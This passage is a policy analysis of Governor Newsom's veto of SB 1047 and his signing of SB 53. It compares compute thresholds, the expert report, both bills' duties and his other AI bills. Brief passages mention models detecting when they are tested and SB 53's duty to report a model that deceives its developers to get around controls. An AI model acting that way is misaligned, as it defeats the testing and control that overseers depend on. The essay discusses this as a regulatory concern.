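Newsom wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to even basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it". This is misleading, because the bill put duties only on a model's developer, and these would have been the same whatever the model was used for. A retailer that put another company's language model on its website would have had no safety duties, and the developer's duties would not have depended on whether customers asked about parcels or chemistry. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, also says that companies building applications on other companies'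 models would have had no such duties.

Newsom's complaint is fairer if he meant that a developer would have borne the full cost of compliance even if all its customers used the model for routine text. But the developer can't know that they will. A model that answers questions about deliveries might also help a customer, or a thief who copied its weights, attack a power grid. A general model's risk depends on everything it can be used for unless someone restricts its uses, and even then the restriction may fail.

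According to the press release, Newsom had asked experts for a science-based "trajectory analysis of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". He did not define "trajectory analysis", but he presumably meant a study of what models can do now and how they are likely to develop. In his statement on the veto, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

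Each of them was partly right. There was good evidence that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, but nobody had shown that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number for its reporting rules, and Heim and Koessler, who support such thresholds, admit that the risk at any given level is highly uncertain. There was even less evidence about the biology model. Still, the bill would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted before regulating, because it would have required developers to test large models and record the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

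### How well computation tracks capability

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) have provided more evidence since the veto in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared the training computation of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, controlling for release date and developer. Ten times more computation raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

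Among the most capable models, computation explained 80–90% of performance. The computation behind the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than better methods could account for. This supports SB 1047's approach, because developers still needed enormous computing power to build the most capable model. A threshold near the top would have covered the models most likely to do something no earlier model could.

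Mertens and colleagues found almost the reverse below the frontier. The computation needed to score 15%, after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. If the computation needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations also fell 50-fold, a later developer could match it with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the threshold. However, the fall may be slower for difficult tasks, since 15% is a low score that a model had already reached in January 2023.

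Small developers may also benefit less from this progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the improvement that researchers attribute to better algorithms may come from training at larger scale. A method that saves a lot of computation in a huge training run may save little in a small one.

Training computation also doesn't measure what developers do with a model after training. Heim and Koessler report that later improvements, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. At the upper end, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says can dramatically change the model's risks. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none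 of the existing threshold regimes it surveys imposes obligations based on this kind of computation.

The evidence therefore supports using a threshold to find the newest and most capable models, but not to separate dangerous models from harmless ones permanently. If a dangerous ability first appears in the largest models, SB 1047 would have covered it then. A few years later, a model with the same ability might cost a fraction as much to train, and its developer would have had no duties under the bill. Fixing the threshold at $100 million made this problem worse. Newsom's objection is thus stronger against the bill as it would have worked in 2030 than in 2025. By 2030 the state could have learned from several years of tests on the larger models, but only if it had passed a law requiring those tests.

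Thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, many of which would no longer be exceptional. SB 1047's cost test and annual revision would have reduced the number of models covered, but would also have left out more of the cheaper ones.

### Why not sign the bill and add to it?

If the bill covered too few models, the obvious remedy was another law for the rest. Biden's order had already set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains. The imaginary biology model is ten times that limit. The order is no longer in force, as Peppin et al. (2025) note, but Newsom could have signed SB 1047 and asked the Legislature for a similar biology bill the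 following year.

A similar debate continues in Europe, where the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes extending the law's coverage to one biology model under the existing rules. The EU can do this because its threshold only creates a presumption, and a model can be covered in other ways.

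Lowering SB 1047's limits for all models would have been a much worse remedy. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) found that the model size needed to reach a given average score on several tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and similar campaigns. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia chip, would have been more than enough for any of them, and ten second-hand ones cost a few thousand dollars in total.

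These harms are far smaller than the mass casualties SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and Puri admits that such small models might not carry out every campaign successfully. But in the study, ordinary work such as predicting protein structures and detecting spam took more computing power than the attacks did, so a limit low enough to stop the attackers would first stop scientists and businesses. This supports Newsom's doubts about size as a measure for small models. Any extra rules for them would have to select models by something else, such as their training data or tested abilities.

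Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would obviously have been less likely to sign the bill if it had covered smaller models too. More companies would have opposed a broader bill, including startups that SB 1047 exempted. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether a single person in California believed that Newsom's real reason for the veto was that the bill wasn't comprehensive enough.

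This objection would be strong if Newsom had wanted the same duties for more models, but he wanted the law to consider how people use a system. Such a law could place light duties on most small models and strict ones on a few. Mowshowitz recognises that the point about use was central to Newsom's case, and calls it wrong rather than nonsensical. The objection does succeed against Newsom's sentence about false security, which makes sense only if covering more models would have been an improvement.

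### A filter for further scrutiny

Supporters also reply that Newsom misunderstood what thresholds are for. Heim and Koessler agree that computation is a very crude measure of risk. More computation usually makes a model better at predicting its data, which usually makes it more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm, but each of these relationships is loose. They therefore recommend using a threshold only as an initial filter to decide which developers must report to the government and test their models. The test results would then largely determine what precautions each developer must take.

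A filter that selects models for closer scrutiny has to be cheap and work early. Developers can estimate a model's training computation before they start, and an outsider can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. A computation threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model. Tests of a model's abilities measure danger better, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and they are too expensive to require of every student project. US environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they study its risks in detail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats computation, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different functions that cannot replace one another.

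On this view, Newsom was wrong to treat a size-based threshold and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks" as alternatives. SB 1047 used the threshold to decide which developers had to evaluate the risks. Before releasing a model above the threshold, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable.

But SB 1047 used size for more than choosing which models to examine. Heim and Koessler would let a developer drop precautions that prove unnecessary, but the bill would not. Even if a model had passed every test, its developer would still have needed an outside audit and a signed compliance statement every year, and the ability to shut the model down. The bill did tie some duties to risk, since it required reasonable care and security appropriate to the model's risks. Newsom could have objected that too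 many duties depended on size alone, which an amendment could have fixed, but his letter objects to the use of size itself.

The filter also misses the biology model, which is below the threshold however dangerous it may be. Heim and Koessler accept this and say other rules should deal with such models. Their argument is a good defence of SB 1047 as one law among several, but California had no comparable law for dangerous small models.

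### Too narrow and too broad

Wiener complained that, according to the letter, his bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both criticisms can be true. If what matters is how people use a system, a rule based on size can cover large systems with harmless uses and miss small ones with dangerous uses.

| | High-risk use | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| **Large model** | SB 1047 and a use-based law both apply | Only SB 1047 applies |
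| **Small model** | Only a use-based law applies | Neither applies |

Newsom objected that the bill was too narrow because it left out small models in high-risk uses, and too broad because it covered large models in routine ones. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's examples of both: smaller models sometimes help run electrical grids or handle medical records, while bigger ones answer customer service questions. The two objections are consistent if regulation should depend on how a model is deployed.

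For many harms, how a model is used is a better basis for regulation than its size. Heim and Koessler themselves say that rules against discrimination in hiring or education should depend on the application, whatever the model's size. A hospital that lets a small model decide which patients to treat first should probably have more duties than a shop that uses a large one to write advertisements. Newsom said the bill ignored high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data, which are well suited to assessing this kind of harm.

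Use-based laws are poorly suited to catastrophic harm. Someone who uses the biology model to design a virus is not making a critical decision about a patient or handling private data, and does not register the project as high-risk. A use-based law can punish that person afterwards, but it is unlikely to prevent the harm unless it also places duties on whoever built or released the model. Newsom's criterion could therefore miss his own example of a dangerous small model. The large language model poses the same problem, because its developer must decide whether to release it before knowing who will use it and for what.

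Mowshowitz adds that use-based laws could burden small companies more than SB 1047 would have, because every business that deploys AI would have to show that it had avoided a growing list of forbidden outcomes. He quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who shared this concern and pointed out that Newsom's own administration already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. But in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had campaigned against SB 1047, called it a fundamental mistake to regulate technology rather than applications.

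Newsom's position is therefore coherent, and some experts share it. It is weakest on the catastrophic risks he said the state must not wait to address.

### What the letter leaves out

Newsom did not use the words "open source" or "chilling effect" in the letter, although both were among his main concerns at Dreamforce twelve days earlier. Ng still celebrated the veto as a victory for open source. Newsom wrote about innovation only in general terms. He began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

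Mowshowitz thinks Newsom's spoken and written reasons conflict. He argues that Newsom worried in September about burdening small developers, then vetoed the bill because it exempted them. This slightly misstates Newsom's remark at Dreamforce, which was about the open-source community and so partly about whether a few large companies would keep publishing their models. The reasons are still in tension, though, because a law that reached small models could burden that community far more directly than SB 1047 would have.

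Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi seems to have missed the change. She thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" dominate AI, although his veto message criticised the bill for not covering small models. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to show that the veto was based on principle.

Newsom may have had innocent reasons for omitting the open-source objection. Wiener's amendments had weakened it, and Newsom's staff may have advised him to drop an argument that the bill's supporters could easily answer. He may also have found the objection to size more convincing once he had studied the bill. A less innocent explanation is that the objection to size was easier to defend in public. In a poll that Ball had helped to word neutrally, 62% of respondents supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Voters who want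 more protection from AI may forgive a veto more readily if the governor says the bill protects them too little than if he says it might cause problems for Meta.

A veto has to come with written objections, so Newsom had to give reasons whatever his motives were. The letter shows which reasons he was willing to defend, but not how much each one mattered to him or whether he would have signed a bill without the faults he listed. Political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that people in Sacramento who could not judge the technical arguments might have "decided to err on the side of caution". A governor who vetoed the bill out of caution would still have had to list specific objections.

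His concessions are slightly better evidence, because they would have made it awkward for him to veto a later bill by arguing that the risk was imaginary or that the federal government should handle it. But he risked little by making them, since he was vetoing SB 1047 anyway and they made the veto less disappointing to the bill's supporters.

The history of the size objection suggests that it was not decisive. The bill had used computation to determine which models it covered since its early drafts, and Newsom had heard Fei-Fei Li criticise a size-based bill at his own event in May. Yet Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill went through the Legislature. If size was the obstacle, Newsom had about three months after hearing Li to say so while legislators could still change the bill. He also signed SB 53 a year later, although it too uses a computation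 threshold. He may have cared less about the threshold than about the duties that came with it.

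## What SB 53 changed and what Newsom said when he signed it

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, though both bills select AI models by size. On the day of the veto, he commissioned a report from outside experts, and Senator Wiener based SB 53 partly on that report. In a message to the Senate, Newsom explained why he signed SB 53.

### The experts Newsom chose

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom promised to work "thoughtfully — and swiftly" on an alternative and to take it up with the Legislature in its next session, according to his office. He asked Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to lead the work. Li and Chayes had been his guests at the AI summit in May. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court, runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

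Li's appointment left Newsom open to the complaint that he had given the question to one side of the debate. Fortune (2024) described her as a vocal opponent of SB 1047 who had written in the magazine that it would harm American innovation. Her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. In her statement for the governor's announcement, Li said that governing AI effectively required scientific evidence on how to encourage innovation and reduce risk. She did not mention the bill or her company.

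Her company, World Labs, is a weak reason for suspicion. SB 1047 would have covered it only if it had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train one model, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The first amount was over two-fifths of all the money the company had raised. Her group's report also advised against the usual tests of company size, and someone protecting a start-up would probably have welcomed those tests.

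At his own event in May, Newsom had heard Li criticise size-based rules and Chayes defend open-source AI, so he knew those views before he appointed them as two of his three advisers. Their agreement with parts of his veto message is therefore weak support for it. Their case for regulation carries more weight because it did not simply repeat what they had told him at the event.

The group consulted more widely than one might expect from its leadership. It published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. Its two dozen outside reviewers included Miles Brundage, who had criticised how California's Democrats defended the veto.

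CalMatters found praise for the draft on both sides. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised it for taking care not to duplicate existing laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, called it progress but wanted more specific proposals. Jonathan Mehta Stein, whose organisation had co-sponsored bills to protect voters from AI, complained that it mainly urged California to wait and see. Both sides could praise the draft partly because it committed the state to little. Wiener said his office was considering which recommendations to put into SB 53.

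### What the report recommended

Newsom's office released the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report argues neither for nor against any particular bill. It recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify", in which the state draws on what developers know about their own models, but outsiders can check what the developers say.

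Developers currently disclose little. A transparency index gave the major ones an average of 32% for the sources of their training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for their models' effects once people use them. Bommasani and colleagues want more public information in all three areas, and on security and pre-release testing. They argue that publishing it would cost companies little, because companies already produce much of it for their own use.

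A developer can only disclose what it knows. Outside evaluators are more numerous and more varied than a company's own staff, and they have no commercial tie to it, but many companies' terms of service prohibit outside testing. The report therefore favours a "safe harbor", which would protect researchers from bans and lawsuits when they test models in the public interest.

The report also supports protection for whistleblowers. Existing laws mostly protect employees who report illegal acts, but a company could release a dangerous model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Legislators might therefore protect warnings about a wider range of conduct. The report leaves open whether to include contractors, because wider protection improves accountability but costs companies more.

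Bommasani and colleagues suggest requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them voluntarily. They would start with a short list of reportable harms and extend it later, because broad criteria in other fields have produced so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find.

The experts gave little support to the distinction Newsom had drawn at Dreamforce between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. They argued that policy should rest on predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as on harms already observed. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode, they wrote, to know that it would do great damage. They quoted an international scientific report on the "evidence dilemma", in which early precautions may prove useless but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 quotes the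 same warning.

"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" describes how the evidence had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a virology test. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models could also often detect when they were being tested, so tests might underestimate the harm the models could do.

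These findings gave Newsom a better reason to regulate in 2025 than he had in 2024. But they do not explain his choice between the two bills, because stronger evidence of danger is a reason to accept a stricter law, and SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) had refused to accept a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. The report carefully reviews existing research but does not forecast AI's progress. It finds that experts disagree about whether AI will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that there is some evidence for each view. Much of the uncertainty Newsom had complained about remained.

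### What the report said about thresholds

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold by what they measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example | The report's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable at present |
| The cost of the model | Computation used in training | Not to be used alone |
| The model's abilities | Results on tests of hacking skill | Promising, but few tests are trustworthy enough yet |
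| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not have the information |

They reject ordinary measures of company size because small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Even OpenAI and Anthropic are small by some conventional measures. Rules based on these measures might also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

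Their objections to using computation as a measure are mostly ones that experts had raised before. Models that handle text, images or sound need very different amounts of computation, and it is hard to count when a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Yet money and the size of the training data are worse measures of cost, because they are difficult to compare between developers. The difficulty of comparing spending is an objection to SB 1047's $100 million test in particular.

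According to the report, a good threshold lets a developer know early whether the law applies to it, uses a quantity that people agree how to measure, and lets outsiders check the result. If legislators use computation at all, the report concludes, it may work best as an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler had recommended before the veto. The report also says the state should be able to change the number or replace the measure altogether.

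The report therefore agrees with Newsom that computation is a poor measure of danger, but not that a law should avoid using it.

### The two bills compared

Secondary accounts of SB 53 differ on its figures. GovTech, for example, reports that SB 53 applies to companies with more than $100 million invested in their model, but the law contains no such test. The SB 53 figures below come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the SB 1047 figures come from AGORA's copy of that bill's final text.

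| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or of costly fine-tuned versions of such models | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million |
| **Harm in question** | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
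| **Safety plan** | Write before training, follow and publish, with redactions | Large developers write, follow and publish, with redactions |
| **Release** | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| **Audits** | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None |
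| **Liability** | Duty of reasonable care; the attorney general could seek damages and court orders | No duty of care; the attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **Whistleblowers** | All employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents |
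| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| **Public computing** | Plan for a state computing cluster, CalCompute, if funded | The same |

SB 53 has two levels of duty. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a general language model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations has to report critical safety incidents, refrain from misleading people about catastrophic risk, and publish basic information such as the model's intended uses. It doesn't have to write a safety plan, which the act calls a frontier AI framework, or publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and the act's civil penalties don't apply to it. If the start-up belonged to a company with $1 billion in revenue, it would have the full set of duties.

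SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it judges whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses its own policies on these topics, and the act does not set a limit on acceptable risk. But once the developer has published its framework, it has to follow it, and the attorney general can sue if it does not.

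This turns voluntary promises into enforceable ones. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Journalists and competitors would notice, which may discourage some changes.

The bills differ in which incidents developers must report, as well as how quickly. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a powerful model's weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. This follows the experts' advice to start with a short list of harms, but the state may not learn of a theft until it is too late to do much about it.

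SB 53 includes some requirements that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

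### Did SB 53 meet Newsom's objections?

Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 was that it regulated models by their cost and computation rather than their actual risks. SB 53 dropped the cost test, kept the same computation threshold and added a revenue test. Revenue is even further from what Newsom wanted, since it measures the company rather than the model.

The combination avoids one fault the experts had found in tests of company size, which is that they can cover companies that are only trying out AI. A bank with enormous revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model. The law still has the other fault, since a small company with a dangerous model has fewer duties than a large company with a safer one.

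SB 53 dropped the cost test, so it also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for $100 million or less, which SB 1047 would not have covered.

Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 does less about them than SB 1047 would have done, so if SB 1047 risked giving the public a false sense of security, SB 53 does too. The hypothetical biology model trained on protein and gene sequences falls outside SB 53 both because it used too little computation and because the act covers only models with broad training data and general abilities. SB 1047 did not require models to be general, so it would have covered a specialised model that was large enough. The Legislature admits in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day need another law.

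SB 53 also does not adopt Newsom's proposed alternative, which was to consider how people use a system. Developers must publish a model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, but their duties are the same whatever those uses are.

SB 53 does more to meet Newsom's complaint about stringent standards for basic functions. Under SB 1047, the developer of a large model that only answers questions about parcels would have needed yearly audits and a way to shut the model down. SB 53 still applies to that developer, but its standards are not very stringent. The developer mostly has to write documents, publish them and follow them.

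Newsom called adaptability critical, and his office lists the yearly review of SB 53's definitions among the law's strengths. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It must consider how early a company can know that the law applies to it, how complex it is to decide this, and whether outsiders can check the decision. These considerations closely follow the experts' criteria. The Legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt any change the department recommends.

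SB 1047's review was stronger, because the agency in charge could have changed the number of operations itself, with the approval of a board on which the governor would have appointed five of the nine members. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only propose changes, but it can propose replacing computation with another measure, which SB 1047's agency could not have done. SB 53 is also flexible because companies revise their own frameworks, so the rules can change quickly if the companies want them to. It is hard to see why Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 for being too rigid, would find SB 53 more adaptable unless he trusted developers to update their frameworks as needed.

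SB 53 did better on the demand for evidence, at least formally, because it cites a report by Newsom's own experts. But the experts did not endorse 10²⁶ operations or any other number, so the threshold has no better scientific basis in SB 53 than it had in SB 1047.

Newsom had also written that bad actors should face severe consequences. Few people would call SB 53's penalties severe, even though the attorney general can seek them before any harm occurs and a company could be penalized for several violations. For the hypothetical delivery model, which cost $210 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $21 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, and up to $63 million for a later one. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

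Newsom's objection to regulating models by size and his points about small models and how models are used apply equally to both bills, so they cannot by themselves explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

A defender of Newsom could reply that a crude threshold is tolerable when it triggers only light duties. If SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, its developer has to publish some documents, most of which it probably writes anyway. The same mistake under SB 1047 would have meant audits and legal liability. A threshold with light duties is close to the experts' idea of a filter, because disclosure helps the state find out which developers need closer attention.

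The reply works well for models that the law covers unnecessarily, but not for dangerous models that it leaves out, because lighter duties for large developers do not reveal the risks of small models. It also depends on a distinction that Newsom did not make in his veto message. He asked whether the state should use cost and computation or evaluate actual risks, and did not suggest that size would be enough for a milder law. He may have meant this without saying so, or the experts may have persuaded him that size was acceptable as a filter.

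### What Wiener gave up

Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly complain that SB 53 left out the parts most likely to prevent a catastrophe. SB 53 has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no damages. It also omits the requirement that companies renting out computing power identify customers who buy enough to train a frontier model. The Legislature wrote in the act that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care, but the act does not require them to take it.

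An earlier version of SB 53 still required independent audits every year, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. The final text does not require them, probably because of the Assembly's amendments of 5 September, which the California Legislature's analysis describes.

SB 53 adopted more of the experts' advice on transparency than on outside verification. Several of its findings copy the report's main principles almost word for word. Bommasani and colleagues had named three key instruments for greater transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information. The matching sentence in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations. The act also omits the safe harbor for outside researchers. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but developers can report that none were.

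The experts had warned that transparency alone does not guarantee that anyone will answer for harm or compensate the victims. They also wrote that some scholars fear "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real change. The three leaders nevertheless endorsed SB 53 on the day Newsom signed it, saying that it "moves us towards" their principles.

In terms of the veto model, SB 53's sponsors evidently accepted a bill much lighter than their ideal because the alternative was no law. One of them, Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047.

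The changes between the bills do not match the reasons Newsom gave for the veto. He criticised SB 1047 for regulating models by size, but SB 53 still does. SB 53 dropped the provisions on audits, shutdowns and damages, which his message did not mention. His phrase "stringent standards" could include them, but someone who had read only the veto message would have expected a very different second bill, perhaps one with strict duties for hospitals and power companies that use AI. This suggests that the message does not give his full reasons, but it is not conclusive, because Wiener may have dropped some provisions to win over legislators or companies rather than the governor.

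### The signing message

A governor has to give his objections when he vetoes a bill but need not explain why he signs one. Micheli (2025) notes in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that the state constitution does not mention signing messages and that they are not binding. Governors use them to express their intentions, give instructions to an agency or ask for further legislation. Newsom's signing message for SB 53 was therefore optional, and he had more freedom over its contents than he had with his SB 1047 veto message in 2024.

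In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) writes that the act will help the state monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. He presents the act as the result of the report, which he calls a roadmap for balancing innovation with public safety. He does not mention SB 1047, his veto, small models, high-risk uses or sensitive data, and he does not explain why he now accepts a threshold based on computation.

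If size had been Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, the signing message was the natural place to explain how SB 53 had resolved it. He had no duty to do so, though, and politicians seldom draw attention to their own inconsistencies.

Newsom's main theme in signing SB 53 was balance. In the press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), he says the state can protect communities while the industry thrives, and that the law "strikes that balance". He had told Clinton much the same five days earlier. This does little to explain his decision, because almost any governor would describe a bill he signed as balanced. Wiener's statement in the release is more informative. He thanked the administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", whereas a year earlier he had complained that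 he received no such help.

Newsom also presents the act as a model for other governments, writing that California can provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Bommasani and colleagues had used nearly the same words in their June report. His opening description of the act, as oversight of the "use, assessment, and governance" of advanced AI, also comes almost directly from the report. That description fits the report better than the act, which hardly regulates use. The borrowing suggests that Newsom or his staff wrote the message with the report at hand. It also made signing the act look like the completion of a plan he had begun with the veto.

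The longest part of the message concerns the federal government. Newsom repeats his 2024 point that a law for California alone might be justified if Congress failed to act. When he released the report in June, his office attacked a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He is more conciliatory in the signing message. If the federal government adopts standards at least as protective as SB 53, he wants California to align its rules with them so that companies do not face duplicate or conflicting requirements.

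SB 53 already provides for this in incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and the state will treat it as complying with California's. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rules no longer meet that condition.

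There is no equivalent arrangement for frameworks, reports on new models or whistleblowers. Newsom asks the Legislature to watch federal developments and align the law further with them if necessary, while keeping SB 53's "high bar". Companies could read this as an assurance that he would support replacing more of the state's rules with federal ones, and supporters of regulation as a promise that he would not accept weaker rules.

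## The other AI bills he signed and vetoed

Newsom also signed or vetoed dozens of other bills on AI and technology. They are a better guide to what he accepts than SB 1047 and SB 53 alone.

### What he signed in 2024

According to Lazzaro, Newsom told Benioff at Dreamforce on 17 September 2024 that 38 AI bills were still on his desk. He signed five others that week. On 29 September, the day he vetoed SB 1047, the Office of the Governor of California announced that he had signed 17 bills in 30 days on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. The announcement lists 18 bills, including the five from the week of Dreamforce, so at most 13 of the 38 are on it. He did not necessarily veto the rest, because his count of 38 may have included bills on other kinds of AI. The share he signed can't be calculated without a list of the 38.

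| Subject | Laws | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require labels on political advertisements made with AI; make large platforms remove or label deceptive material; ban people from knowingly distributing it near an election |
| Performers' likenesses | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Require consent for digital copies of dead performers; limit contracts that allow copies of living ones |
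| Sexual images | AB 1831, SB 926, SB 981, SB 1381 | Extend child pornography law to AI images; make it a crime to distribute realistic fakes that distress the person shown; make social media companies accept reports and remove such images |
| Origin of content | SB 942 | Requires developers to mark AI output and offer tools for detecting it |
| Data | AB 1008, AB 2013 | Apply privacy law to personal information stored in AI systems; require developers to describe their training data |
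| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Require disclosure when AI writes to patients about clinical matters; limit insurers' use of AI |
| Infrastructure and state government | SB 896 | Requires the state to study threats from AI and to say when it uses AI to communicate |
| Education | AB 2876, SB 1288 | Promote AI literacy; set up a working group on AI in schools |
| Definition | AB 2885 | Gives AI a single definition in state law |

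AB 2655 was probably the most burdensome of these laws for technology companies. During set periods before and after an election, it required any platform with at least a million Californian users to remove or label deceptive election material that people reported. A company would have had to judge many reports quickly, and candidates, election officials and prosecutors could have asked a court to make it comply. According to Lazzaro, no earlier US law had put such a duty on social media platforms. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms, and AB 2839 because it violated the First Amendment.

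AB 2013 costs companies less. It requires AI developers to post information on their websites about the data they used to train a system. However, this information may help competitors, or authors who suspect that a company copied their work. AB 2013 and SB 942 both regulate the developer, regardless of what its customers do with the system. Newsom had signed both before he vetoed SB 1047, so he had already accepted rules for developers that, like those in SB 53, mainly required disclosure.

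The laws on performers' likenesses place almost no burden on AI developers, because the duties fall mainly on studios and others who hire actors. Under AB 2602, a contract that lets a studio use a digital copy of an actor is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor was not represented by a lawyer or union.

SB 1120 is closest to the kind of law Newsom asked for in his veto message, one that considers whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. An insurer that uses AI to help decide whether to pay for a treatment must base the decision on the patient's own medical history. The software may not replace a health professional's judgment. The law applies equally to large and small models.

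Newsom signed SB 896 on the same day he vetoed SB 1047. SB 896 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. The office had begun by studying energy, and Newsom told it to study water next and then communications. He was therefore willing to sign a bill about hypothetical catastrophes, but this one gave the work to a state agency and placed no safety duties on AI companies, which were already helping with the energy study.

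### Trucks, browsers, news and addictive feeds

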